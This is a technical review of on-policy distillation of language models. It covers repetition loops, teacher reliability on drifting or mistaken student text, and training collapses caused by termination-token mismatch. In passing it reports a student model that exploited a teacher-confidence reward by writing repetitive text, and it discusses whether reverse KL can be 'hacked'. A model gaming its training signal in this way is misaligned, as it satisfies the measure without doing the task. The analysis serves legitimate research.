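These tests support a literal reading of Thinking Machines Lab's claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" from the teacher's point of view. The KL inside loops was close to zero, and Qwen3-8B kept repeating when it took over from the student. Its probabilities were valid in the sense that they matched what it would do next, at least as far as greedy decoding can show.

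The teacher's next-token probabilities were not a valid measure of text quality. In *AuXSpec*, the loss per token inside the loops was about one-seventh of the loss before them, so scoring the text by its agreement with the teacher would have rated the loops as the best part. The tests on fixed models can't show whether training on these probabilities makes a student better or worse.

For whole rollouts, a stronger version of the claim is still true. Suppose a student loops in half of its rollouts and the teacher would loop in only 1% of its own. The KL between their distributions over whole texts is then at least

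$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

because it can't be smaller than the KL for a single yes-or-no property of those texts. The student therefore can't hide its loops from the total. But over rollouts of 7,000 tokens, 1.6 nats is an average of only about 0.0002 per token. And if the teacher comes to expect the loop gradually, as the test by Zhang, Liao and colleagues suggests, much of that penalty may fall on ordinary-looking tokens before the first repetition.

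## Tests in which the teacher is given a long or mistaken student text

Student text can be far from anything a teacher would write even when it isn't repetitive. It may run to thousands of tokens, use an unfamiliar style or build on a false equation. Several teams have tested teachers on such text by cutting off a student's rollout and having the teacher finish it. The teachers solved fewer problems this way than they did from scratch, and one teacher's success rate fell by more than half. In some of these tests, the teacher's next-token probabilities also became less concentrated, whereas in a repetition loop they become more concentrated.

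### How much accuracy the teacher loses

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, gave a 32-billion-parameter teacher the beginnings of AIME solutions written by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. In a curve fitted to the results, the teacher's success rate falls from about 70% for very short prefixes to 48% for prefixes of 14,000 tokens. When the prefixes came from a student already trained with OPD, the rate at 14,000 tokens was about 31%.

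Liu and colleagues conclude that student text drifts outside the teacher's knowledge, and that OPD makes this worse. Problem difficulty could explain part of both results. A 14,000-token prefix can only come from a rollout at least that long, and long rollouts probably come from harder problems. A trained student may also finish easier problems in fewer tokens, so its long prefixes would come from even harder problems.

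Cutting every rollout at the same share of its length avoids this, because the mix of problems stays the same. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for two pairs of models on five sets of competition problems. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a third pair on eight sets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

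| Teacher and student | Teacher alone | Teacher finishing student text | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 61.0% | 28.9% from halfway, 22.4% from 90% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.6% | 37.1% from halfway, 36.5% from 90% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 53.7%, averaged over 20% to 80% | 22.5% |

The last column is a break-even point, because a student that continues its own prefix produces an ordinary rollout and so solves, on average, as many problems as it does from the start. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the teacher's lead over the student at each cut. In the first pair, that lead shrinks from 48.5 percentage points on the bare problem to 9.9 at the 90% mark, and in the second from 17.1 to 6.9.

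By the same reasoning, if the teacher continued its own rollouts from the halfway point, its average score would stay at 61%, provided it had enough tokens left to finish. The length of the text alone therefore can't explain the drop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list the lack of a test on the teacher's own prefixes as a limitation, but the average accuracy in that test is predictable. It is still unclear how much of the drop comes from the student's mistakes and how much from a writing style unfamiliar to the teacher.

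Style may account for much of the difference between the first and third rows. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, and a base model's text may steer it away from doing so. Most of its loss had already occurred a quarter of the way through that text, where it scored 32.8%. In the third row, neither model used a separate long reasoning stage, and the teacher lost only about four points. Many of the base model's prefixes could also still be completed correctly, since Qwen3-4B reached 47.7% from the 90% mark after RL on finishing such text.

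Ma and colleagues found that a teacher can get better at solving problems without getting much better at finishing a student's work. They trained their teacher with ordinary RL, starting from the bare problem. Its score rose by 3.8 points when it solved problems from scratch, but by only 0.5 when it continued from student prefixes.

*O²PD* (2026) found changes in the same direction on MATH-500, an easier problem set on which the teacher's accuracy was 85.8% and the student's was 73.8%. The teacher did worse when given longer prefixes written by the student, and the student did better when given longer prefixes written by the teacher.

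The teacher's signal might be weaker on unfamiliar text even when the text is good. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher and varied which model wrote the prefixes for training. The student learned most from prefixes written by Qwen3-8B and less from those written by larger or stronger models, which presumably made fewer mistakes. But the effect depends on the task, and the teachers remained reliable on the students' text when the task was searching for information or answering questions that require combining several facts.

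### Separating length from mistakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, sorted student rollouts by whether the final answer was correct, then cut them at different points and had the teacher continue. The teacher was the same model as the student, with the reference solution added to its prompt. As the prefix got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on incorrect rollouts but stayed level or rose on correct ones. The incorrect text therefore misled the teacher even though its prompt contained a correct solution.

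The result suggests that mistakes do more damage than length, but sorting rollouts by outcome exaggerates the contrast. If the student finished these rollouts itself, it would almost always reach the right answer from near the end of a correct rollout and almost never from near the end of an incorrect one. Its two curves would separate in the same way, even though the model had not changed. The useful measure is how far the teacher's curve stays above the student's on the incorrect rollouts.

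Wang, Luo and colleagues also tracked the teacher's entropy, averaged over all tokens up to each position. The curves for correct and incorrect rollouts nearly overlapped at first. After they last crossed, at about 100 tokens in the main experiment, the average was higher on incorrect rollouts. Higher entropy was therefore a weak sign that something had gone wrong, and only when averaged over many rollouts.

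The teacher is more certain of the next token when it writes the text itself. Liu and colleagues found that its peak probability, the probability of its most likely next token, fell as the student's text got longer but stayed significantly higher on the teacher's own text. The peak probability also jumped as soon as the teacher took over from the student, though by less after 14,000 tokens of student text than after 2,000. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) reports that the teacher's average entropy generally kept falling as its continuation got longer.

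OPD doesn't benefit from this recovery, because the teacher never writes any of the text. The teacher can also regain confidence without regaining accuracy. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it became more confident right after a long prefix but still failed on about half of the problems.

### What an uncertain teacher can still teach

Liu and colleagues argue that an uncertain teacher gives no useful correction. In the extreme case, it spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary $V$. The advantage of token $v$ is then

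$$A(v) = -\ln |V| - \ln \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the student's probability. The teacher contributes the same constant for every token, so the differences between tokens depend only on the student. Such a teacher can't distinguish a correct step from a false one.

Liu and colleagues also claim that training then reinforces whatever the student already prefers, which makes it drift further, but the formula implies the opposite. If the student gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives each 0.5, the advantages are −0.59 and +1.61. Training therefore lowers the probability of the student's preferred option and moves the student toward an even split. This is harmful if the student was right and mildly helpful if it was wrong. Drift could still compound, because a student that chooses more randomly may make more mistakes, but not through the reinforcement they describe.

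The argument also depends on how close the teacher's distribution is to uniform. Liu and colleagues measure the teacher's ability to discriminate between the tokens the student might choose as the variance of the teacher's log-probability over those tokens. They bound this variance by $(\ln|V|)^2 - H^2$, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy, so the variance would have to approach zero as the distribution approached uniform. But the proof assumes that no token has a probability below $1/|V|$. Since the probabilities sum to one, this is true only if they are all equal.

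An uncertain teacher can still distinguish sharply between good and bad next words. Suppose it gives about 1% to each of 100 sensible words and 0.001% to a senseless one. Its peak probability is only 1%, but each sensible word scores 6.9 nats higher than the senseless one. That gap would help correct a student that often picked the senseless word. Low confidence weakens the signal when the teacher can't rank the words the student is likely to choose, but not when the teacher has many good options.

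Liu and colleagues examined four tokens from late in training. Where the gap between the models was large and a training step barely reduced it, the student spread its probability over many tokens, while the teacher concentrated its probability on one or two. In those cases the student was slow to learn a prediction that the teacher made confidently, which doesn't fit the idea that teacher uncertainty is the main obstacle. Four tokens are too few to show how common this is.

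### Failed prefixes

A student's mistake creates a different problem if the rest of the solution depends on it. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe failed prefixes, which contain a reasoning error that can be corrected only by retracting it. Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is". The teacher can finish the sentence using 54, or it can write "Wait" and correct the product. Jiang and colleagues argue that the teacher's probabilities are split between these two continuations.

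The direction of the KL divergence affects which option dominates training. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01, and both put the rest on carrying on. With the full-vocabulary loss, forward KL raises the student's score for "Wait" by 0.49 times the learning rate, while reverse KL raises it by only 0.045 times the learning rate, about 11 times less. With the sampled-token loss, the student would also have to sample "Wait", which has a 1 in 100 chance on each try, before the teacher could reward it directly.

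Jiang and colleagues find a further limitation that would remain even with a perfect teacher. If that teacher were writing, it would continue "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56". In OPD the student's text is fixed, so the grading goes like this:

1. After "54", the teacher gives a high probability to "Wait", but the student wrote "so".
2. After "so", the mistake is still uncorrected, and the teacher again gives a high probability to "Wait".
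3. The same happens after "the" and "total". The teacher never grades a prefix in which "Wait" has been written, so it never gets to supply the "56".

The student therefore receives the first word of the correction many times but never the rest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the first word can still help, because a student that has learned to write "Wait" may be able to find the error itself. The limitation also applies only within a single rollout. Once the student starts writing "Wait", the teacher can grade the word that follows it in later rollouts. OPD could teach a correction one step at a time, but each step has to become common in the student's own text before the teacher can teach the next.

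Direct evidence for this split is limited. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability that teachers gave to a set of tokens drawn from 16 phrases associated with corrections. It averaged 6 to 8% on raw student rollouts, compared with less than 2% on rollouts that the teacher had rewritten. A rate of 7% is one token in 14, which is high for words like "Wait". The teacher may repeatedly assign probability to a correction that never appears in the text, or the set may just contain common words. The measurement covers whole rollouts and doesn't locate the errors, and Jiang and colleagues call it a supporting diagnostic rather than direct evidence.

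The average KL was also small on rollouts with both wrong and right answers. Although the teacher had the reference solution in its prompt during these measurements, its predictions agreed with the student's on most tokens of a failed solution, probably because most tokens follow predictably from the text before them, whether or not that text is true.

### When wrong answers score better

A teacher may score a wrong solution above a correct one if it gives high probability to most of the wrong solution's tokens. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distillation Traps and Guards* by sampling 16 student answers to each prompt and comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt. For each answer, they summed the student's log-probability minus the teacher's over all tokens, so a lower total means a better score from the teacher.

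On two sets of math problems, the wrong answer scored better than the correct one for 22 to 39% of prompts. This roughly agrees with Li and colleagues, whose teachers scored a correct rollout above an incorrect one about three-quarters of the time. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the wrong answer scored better for 38 to 66% of prompts, so with some teachers, picking the better-scoring answer was less accurate than choosing at random.

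Larger teachers helped little. For a Qwen3-1.7B student, replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one lowered the share from 36.3% to 34.7% on one of the math sets and raised it from 59.7% to 65.6% on SuperGPQA.

These percentages depend partly on length, because each answer's score is a sum over its tokens. The Qwen3 student's math answers averaged roughly 4,000 tokens, with a gap of about 0.2 nats per token, so an answer 100 tokens longer would score about 20 nats worse, whatever its quality. If wrong answers on SuperGPQA were generally shorter, that alone could make them score better. Token-level training also never compares whole answers, so a bad ranking shows that the teacher's scores measure quality poorly, but not that training on them does harm.

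In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for harm by training on problems that were hard for the student. From 8,000 candidates, they kept 1,034 that a Qwen3-1.7B student solved at most 75% of the time, and used 904 for training. The main teacher was Qwen3-4B. Some versions trained all of the student's parameters, while others trained only a small addition to a frozen student. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the KL divergence kept falling during training. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, the probability of all eight moving in the same direction would be 0.8%.

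That figure overstates the evidence because the eight results are not independent. They share a student, and most of the tests used the same 30 AIME problems. When Yang and colleagues tested the untrained student three times, it scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%. A baseline score that was high by chance could therefore make several configurations look worse at once. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

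Training with the same software raised a weaker student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school math problems, so a general bug is unlikely. But that test changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty together, so it can't show that mistaken prefixes caused the decline in the main experiment. The missing comparison is a run with the main experiment's student and teacher on easier problems.

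Still, the experiment shows that falling KL is not evidence of improvement. The result fits the account of failed prefixes, in which a student can move closer to its teacher by learning to continue its own mistakes more like the teacher would. In a related test, Yang and colleagues used the teacher's likelihood to choose between rewritten versions of a problem. Versions with a higher likelihood tended to produce fewer correct answers (rank correlation −0.41).

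### Whether confidence shows that the teacher is reliable

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the teacher's confidence and success rate both fell as the text drifted. In repetition loops, teachers become almost certain of the next token, yet their signal is at least as poor. Low confidence therefore can't be the general reason a signal is unreliable.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless propose the teacher's peak probability as a measure of its reliability, and offer a proof that a higher peak means the text is closer to what the teacher knows. In slightly simplified notation, the proof establishes that

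$$\max_v q^*(v) - \max_v q_c(v) \;\le\; \beta\, d(c)$$

The teacher's distribution is $q_c$ after the student's prefix $c$ and $q^*$ after the nearest familiar prefix. The distance between the two prefixes is $d(c)$, and $\beta$ limits how sharply the teacher's probabilities can change as the text changes.

The inequality limits how far confidence can fall over a given distance, so a large fall means the text must be far from familiar text. If confidence hasn't fallen, the inequality implies nothing about distance. For example, if the peak probability is 0.6 on familiar text and 0.999 in a loop, the left side is about −0.4, and the inequality holds however strange the text is. Liu and colleagues reach their conclusion by treating this upper limit as an approximate equality, which the inequality doesn't justify.

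A low peak is also hard to interpret without knowing $q^*$, because when a proof can start in several good ways, the teacher's peak may be 0.3 even on text close to its training data.

The smoothness assumption is also a problem. If $\beta$ is small, it implies that changing one token can't change the teacher's next prediction by much, but language models often respond sharply to one token, such as a "not" or a different digit. Confidence also jumps within a token or so when the teacher takes over from the student. Another of the paper's proofs relies on an example in which one token determines whether the next peak is one-third or almost 1. If distance is counted in tokens, that example requires $\beta$ to be at least about two-thirds. Because a probability can't fall by more than 1, the assumption then sets no limit on how far confidence can fall after two changed tokens, for which it allows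 a drop of up to 1.33.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues added a reward for tokens after which the teacher's peak was high. The student scored 46.7% on AIME'24 when this reward had a weight of 1, but 37.1% when the weight was 10. At the higher weight, it tended to write repetitive text, which raised the teacher's confidence without helping to solve the problem. This suggests that a high peak doesn't always mean the text is familiar to the teacher.

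Confidence can be high on a failed prefix as well. After "2x = 10, so x =", a teacher will give "5" a high probability whether or not 2x = 10 is true. The same level of confidence can thus accompany very different signals:

| Student text | Teacher's peak probability | What the signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine step in a sound solution | High | Correct slips |
| Choice between several good steps | Low | Rule out bad steps |
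| Long text that has drifted | Often lower | Less than on familiar text |
| Consequence of an earlier mistake | Often high | Keep the student consistent with the mistake |
| Repetition loop | Close to 1 | Often favor more repetition |

Ignoring tokens where the teacher's confidence is low would remove much of the drifting text, but it would also discard valid training signal where several next steps are good. The loops would remain, because the teacher's confidence is high there. Ignoring high-confidence tokens instead would remove the loops but leave the drift. Averaging confidence over a rollout doesn't help, because a very uncertain stretch followed by a loop can have the same average as an ordinary solution.

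Using a lower and an upper limit together would lose little where both models are already certain of the same token, but it could remove useful corrections where they disagree. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.999 and the student writes another. If the student has written 6 instead of 5 in a calculation, the penalty is one of the most useful corrections OPD can provide. But if the text is stuck in a loop and the student has written a word that would have ended it, the same penalty trains the student to keep repeating. The teacher's confidence is identical in both cases, so a rule needs other information to tell them apart, such as whether the preceding text repeats.

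## Training runs that ended in long, repetitive output

Several teams have seen students with 125 million to about 35 billion parameters fall into repetition loops during on-policy distillation (OPD). In one set of runs, the shift into loops took about 30 training steps. The teacher's and student's probabilities moved closer together as the text got worse, as expected from tests on fixed models. But this would happen whatever started the loops, so the training curves alone can't show that the teacher's signal caused them.

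### An early report from 2023

Gu and colleagues gave no count of how often their small students wrote the repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Their countermeasure was to let the teacher help write the training text. At each position they drew the next token from a mixture of the two models,

$$\tilde{p}(v) = 0.2\,q(v) + 0.8\,\pi(v)$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. They then reweighted the tokens so that the update still approximated one on the student's own text.

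MiniLLM distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million, and tested the effect of removing parts of its method. The full method scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Without mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's when sampling training text, the score was 20.4, below the 23.3 of a student trained only on human-written answers. Without the correction for length, it was 14.7. Reverse KL also fell in these two runs, but the students quickly learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings.

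This is early evidence that text can get worse while KL falls, but the scores don't separate loops from the other two faults. The loss also gave each token credit for later tokens, unlike the token-level loss in most recent runs.

The mixture probably helps by making students less likely to enter loops, since it does little to help them leave. Suppose the student enters a loop with probability 0.05 and the teacher with probability 0.01. A mixture that gives the teacher a weight of 0.2 enters with probability 0.042. If the student then leaves with probability 0.01 per token and the teacher with probability 0.001, the mixture leaves with probability 0.0082, so its loops last longer on average than the student's would alone.

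### A collapse within 30 steps

Luo and colleagues trained three student-teacher pairs on 13,000 math problems. A Qwen2.5-Math student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from R1-Distill-7B, and a 7-billion-parameter student learned from R1-Distill-7B in one pair and from OpenThinker3-7B in the other. The students had first trained on 33,000 written solutions.

The team recorded how many rollouts hit the length limit and how many ended in repetition. They counted a rollout as repetitive if it was longer than 10,000 characters and zlib, a standard compression program, shrank its last 10,000 characters by more than a factor of ten. Ordinary prose shrinks by a factor of two or three, so a loop has to fill roughly 70 to 80% of those characters to count. The measure therefore misses short loops, loops that start near the end, and text that restates the same idea in new words.

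At first, accuracy rose gradually and almost no rollouts were repetitive, although about 50% of the smaller student's rollouts and 23% of the larger student's already hit the length limit. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all rollouts hit the limit and the share of repetitive ones jumped to between 30 and 60%. The same jump occurred on MATH-500 problems set aside for testing, where accuracy dropped suddenly. All three pairs followed this pattern.

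Accuracy drops partly because an answer that reaches the length limit usually has no final result to grade. If nearly every rollout hit the limit but at most 60% counted as repetitive, then at least a third or so were too long for some other reason, or looped in a way that the measure doesn't detect. Repetition may therefore not be the only cause of the growth in length.

Luo and colleagues attribute the suddenness to feedback, in which loops produce updates that produce more loops. That is possible, but a steady change in the student could look just as sudden. Suppose a student enters a loop with 5,000 tokens left before the length limit. If it has a 0.001 probability of leaving the loop at each token, fewer than 1% of such loops last until the limit. If that probability falls to 0.0001, 61% of them do. This change requires the exit token's logit to fall by only about 2.3 relative to the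 repeated token's, which could happen at a constant rate.

The students gained little from OPD overall. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the smaller student scored 28.9% with OPD, compared with 31.9% for a student trained on written solutions to all 46,000 problems. For the larger student, the scores were 43.8% and 44.1%.

### The advantages of repeated tokens

Around the start of the collapse, the average log-probability of the students' tokens rose sharply under both student and teacher. It rose more under the teacher, so the average advantage (the teacher's log-probability minus the student's) jumped. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the training signal favors repetition, but the curves would look the same if the two models were simply disagreeing less. Suppose the student's average rises from −0.40 to −0.05 and the teacher's from −0.60 to −0.06. The average advantage then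 rises from −0.20 to −0.01 but stays negative.

After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was reportedly four to nine times that of other tokens. Luo and colleagues also describe the signals on long, repetitive text as large and positive.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the student samples from the same probabilities that enter the advantage, the average over all its tokens can't be above zero, apart from noise. With $R$ for the average advantage of repeated tokens and $N$ for that of all others, this means

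$$0.3R + 0.7N \le 0$$

If $R$ is positive, $N$ must be negative, and $R$ can be at most 2.3 times $|N|$, so a factor of four to nine is too large.

The figures are consistent if both averages were negative and the average for repeated tokens was four to nine times closer to zero. In the earlier worked example of a loop, ordinary text averaged −0.105 and the loop −0.014, a factor of 7.5. In that case, training would have penalized repeated tokens less than other tokens but not rewarded them on average. Alternatively, the students may have sampled from slightly different probabilities than those used to compute the advantage, for instance through top-p sampling. That mismatch can make every repeated token look rewarded.

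Either way, the comparison doesn't determine whether training lengthened the loops, because it leaves out the tokens that would have ended them.

### One student that got longer and one that got shorter

Yu and colleagues used on-policy distillation (OPD) to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and measured looping on a fixed set of prompts along the way. The student already looped in 16.8% of rollouts before training, and that share rose to 48.4% after one pass over about 17,000 math problems.

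They repeated the training with a second pair of models. The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning (RL). For comparison, they also trained both students without a teacher, using GRPO, a form of RL that grades each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The scores below are averages over nine math benchmarks.

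| Student and training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, untrained | 6.9% | 13,465 | 57% |
| + OPD | 6.9% | 22,395 | 66% |
| + GRPO | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 37.1% | 12,543 | 6% |
| + OPD | 45.7% | 7,657 | 4% |
| + GRPO | 37.8% | 8,048 | 2% |

The average length mostly reflects how many responses never finished. The limit in these tests was 31,744 tokens. If every response without a final answer reached that limit, those responses alone would account for about 20,800 tokens of the first student's 22,395-token average after OPD.

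OPD can thus shorten or lengthen a student's answers. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the student and teacher were at the start, measured by the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens. But the pairs also differ in other ways. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base left out the final answer more than half the time.

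The comparison with GRPO shows that not all training on these problems makes Qwen3-1.7B-Base's output longer. It doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's signal, because GRPO both removes the teacher and adds a reward that only finished answers can receive.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base did learn something from its teacher. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.1% to 25.3%, although its average accuracy didn't change. Perhaps its reasoning improved on some problems, but loops stopped it from finishing answers it would previously have completed.

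In these same runs, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages contributed nearly half of the total gradient. Tokens that continue an established loop can't be in that 1%, because their advantages are close to zero. This fits poorly with the idea that repeated tokens dominate training through large advantages. Tokens that leave a loop could be in the 1%, which would agree with the earlier calculation that students learn to loop mainly because training penalizes exits.

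### Larger students

*SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in much larger models. The teacher was SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that specializes in mathematical proofs. Under plain OPD, two students of similar size, Intern-S2-Preview and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both wrote longer and more repetitive answers as training went on, and more answers hit the limit. Intern-S2-Preview's scores still improved modestly, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's got worse.

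In one answer, the student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, correctly solved an AIME problem, then wrote 972 copies of the same ten sentences about checking its solution. In another, it got stuck partway through a number theory problem and repeated a single token more than 34,000 times. Both answers ended only when they reached the 160,000-token limit.

Some of the growth in length could come from students faithfully imitating the teacher. The teacher, SU-01, can reason for more than 100,000 tokens about a hard problem, while the students' training rollouts ended at 32,000. When a student tried to finish after 20,000 tokens, the teacher may have given stopping a low probability because it would have kept going. He et al. suspect that this happened repeatedly, but excluding the termination tokens from the loss only partly solved the problem.

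This explanation fits the growth in length better than the 972 repetitions, because a teacher that would have written another 80,000 tokens of a proof would presumably have used them to reason. But a student that has learned not to stop must keep writing even when it has nothing to add, and repetition is an easy way to continue.

### Runs that failed in both directions

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach Qwen3-1.7B, and the student's answers grew until they hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. In another run, a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the student eventually wrote only very short, safe openings. Average advantage rose in both runs, so it doesn't indicate which failure is happening.

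Some of their better results also came from training with the second run's teacher. With plain OPD, the student averaged 28.1% over seven benchmarks, up from 4.5% before training. A student that wrote only opening phrases couldn't have scored this well, so the score presumably comes from before the failure or from another run. Training can improve a student before a collapse, as it did in the runs by Luo and colleagues.

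To find out why some teachers worked better than others, the team tracked a quantity they call informativeness,

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A} \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A} \mid \text{incorrect}\big]$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage over a rollout. A negative value means that incorrect rollouts score better. With the strongest of four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, $I$ stayed negative and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned poorly. With the smaller GRPO-trained teacher, it began negative and later rose above zero, and the student ended up ahead of the others.

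Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a misleading signal steers the student in the wrong direction. But loops can make $I$ negative by themselves. Suppose the teacher scores the reasoning in a correct and an incorrect answer equally well, but the incorrect answer ends in a long loop that raises its average to −0.029 per token, compared with −0.105 for the correct one. Then $I$ is about −0.076. A negative value during a run could therefore be a result of looping as well as a cause of it. Measuring $I$ only on the text before any repetition would help separate the two.

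### What developers of large models report

Developers who used OPD at larger scale report more stable training. Upstage combined twelve specialist teachers into a 250-billion-parameter model, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* says that the loss fell stably and entropy decreased without collapsing. *MOPD* reports that the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash matched or exceeded its teachers on most benchmarks after distillation.

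*MOPD* also compares teachers on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With teachers that shared the student's origin, reverse KL started at only about 0.04 per token and declined steadily, while entropy stayed near 0.30. With teachers of different origin, training became less and less stable, and the version with the top-K loss collapsed at around step 18. Entropy would collapse whether the student fell into loops or settled on one short answer, so entropy alone isn't enough to identify the failure.

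Stable loss and entropy curves are weak evidence that a student isn't looping. Loops lower both, so a gradual increase in looping could look like ordinary progress. The average rollout length and the share of rollouts that hit the length limit would be more revealing. Strong benchmark results are also better evidence than stable curves, since a model that looped in half of its answers couldn't match its teachers.

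Some developers have added safeguards against drift. MiMo-V2-Flash's training can combine the teachers' token scores with a reward for the final result, according to Zhang's survey. For the later MiMo-V2.5, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a pool of teachers that includes a frozen copy of the student, which anchors it on prompts where other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar text. DeepSeek switched to the full-vocabulary loss after frequent instability with sampled tokens, which also suggests that keeping training stable takes some effort.

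These results are not enough to estimate how often OPD collapses in general, because researchers who study the failure choose pairs of models that show it, and developers mostly describe the runs that led to a released model.

### Why the curves don't identify a cause

If a software error made a student start repeating itself, the teacher would still give the repeated text high probability, because language models generally do. Reverse KL would fall, average advantage would rise toward zero, and accuracy would drop as answers hit the length limit. Luo and colleagues recorded these same changes, so their curves fit two explanations about equally well: the training signal rewards loops, or something else started them.

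Luo and colleagues argue that the instability is intrinsic to OPD because the teacher and the loss stayed the same throughout. But the length limit, the learning rate and the set of problems also stayed the same, so by the same reasoning any of them could equally be the cause.

The length limit is a plausible cause of the long output. About half of the smaller student's rollouts hit the limit from the start of training, and a rollout cut off there contains no termination token, so it can't reinforce stopping. Longer answers are also more likely to reach the limit, so answers could keep getting longer even without repetitive loops. A mismatch between the student's and teacher's termination tokens could have a similar effect.

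The repetition may also have come from the teachers. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, R1-Distill-7B looped on about half of the AIME problems under greedy decoding. It would loop less often at the temperature of 1 that Luo and colleagues used for training, but a student that copied it perfectly would still loop sometimes.

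## Training experiments that isolate the cause of the collapse

Researchers have to repeat a failed run with one thing changed to find out whether the teacher's signal causes students to loop or only fails to get them out of loops. Zhang, Liao and colleagues did this for one pair of models and traced the collapse to the token that ends an answer. Other teams trained on selected positions, swapped teachers or replaced the teacher's advantages with a constant.

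### Two controls on the termination token

The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ends an answer with an end-of-document token, while the teacher, Qwen3-8B, uses a token that marks the end of a chat turn. When the student finishes a solution, the teacher may also give stopping a high probability, but it puts nearly all of that probability on its own token. The student's end-of-document token therefore gets a very large negative advantage.

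This penalty doesn't teach the student the other ending. The sampled-token loss can reward the teacher's termination token only if the student samples it. The run had 25,600 rollouts (200 steps of 128), so if the student gave that token a probability of one in a million at the end of an answer, it would probably never sample it there. Penalizing the old ending frees some probability for other tokens, but if that ending had a probability of 0.9, the others could grow only about tenfold. In a small simulation by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, the student's most probable token gradually disappeared while the probability of the token the teacher favored stayed near zero.

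A student that stops producing one termination token without learning to produce the other keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Two repeat runs tested whether this caused the collapse. One treated the two termination tokens as the same token when computing the advantage. The other kept the mismatch but set the gradient to zero wherever the student had sampled a termination token.

| | Original | Tokens aligned | Gradient masked |
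|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that hit the length limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Average length in validation, in tokens | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
| Teacher's probability on tokens in both models' top 16 | 0.988 | 0.989 | about 0.99 |

Both changes removed the collapse, and their results were so similar that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Masking is more informative because it works as well as aligning the tokens, even though it gives the student no direct feedback on its termination token. The student therefore didn't need the teacher's help to learn when to stop, and only needed training not to disrupt the way it already ended its responses.

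The student still hit the length limit in 25% of rollouts. This is probably an increase, since the same student hit the limit in 14% of rollouts at the start of a related run. The teacher's solutions may simply be longer, or some loops may remain. The team reports lengths for the two controls but not how often their rollouts looped.

The last row of the table shows that agreement between the models was about 0.99 in the collapsed run and in both healthy ones, so monitoring agreement couldn't have revealed the collapse.

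Sampling only one token per position isn't the cause either, because the team's top-K run also ended with every rollout at the length limit. That run left the termination tokens unchanged, and average length grew from 1,200 to 4,100 tokens on math problems and from 800 to 4,000 on programming problems. The top-K loss can include the teacher's termination token even when the student hasn't sampled it, but it scales the update by the student's probability for that token, which is close to zero.

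The top-K runs also suggest that failing to stop and looping are partly separate problems. Under the team's lenient definition of a loop, the share of validation outputs containing one peaked at 81% on math and 52% on code, then fell to 42% and 30% by the end of training, when almost no training rollouts were finishing. Students that fail to stop seem to fill the remaining length with other text as well as repetition.

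### A penalty the student can avoid

Zhang, Liao and colleagues also tested whether any token with a huge negative advantage would destabilize training. They started from the version with aligned termination tokens and set the teacher's log-probability for one ordinary token to −10 wherever the student wrote it. They repeated this in separate runs for five tokens, including "The" and "So". In each run, the student nearly stopped using the penalized token. One token fell from 1.8% of the generated text to 0.02%. Accuracy was only slightly below the 18.5% that the student reached without the penalty.

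The team concludes that a mismatch does serious harm only if the teacher puts almost all its probability on a token that the answer needs and the student can't produce. For example, the student needs a termination token to finish an answer, while "So" at the start of a sentence is optional.

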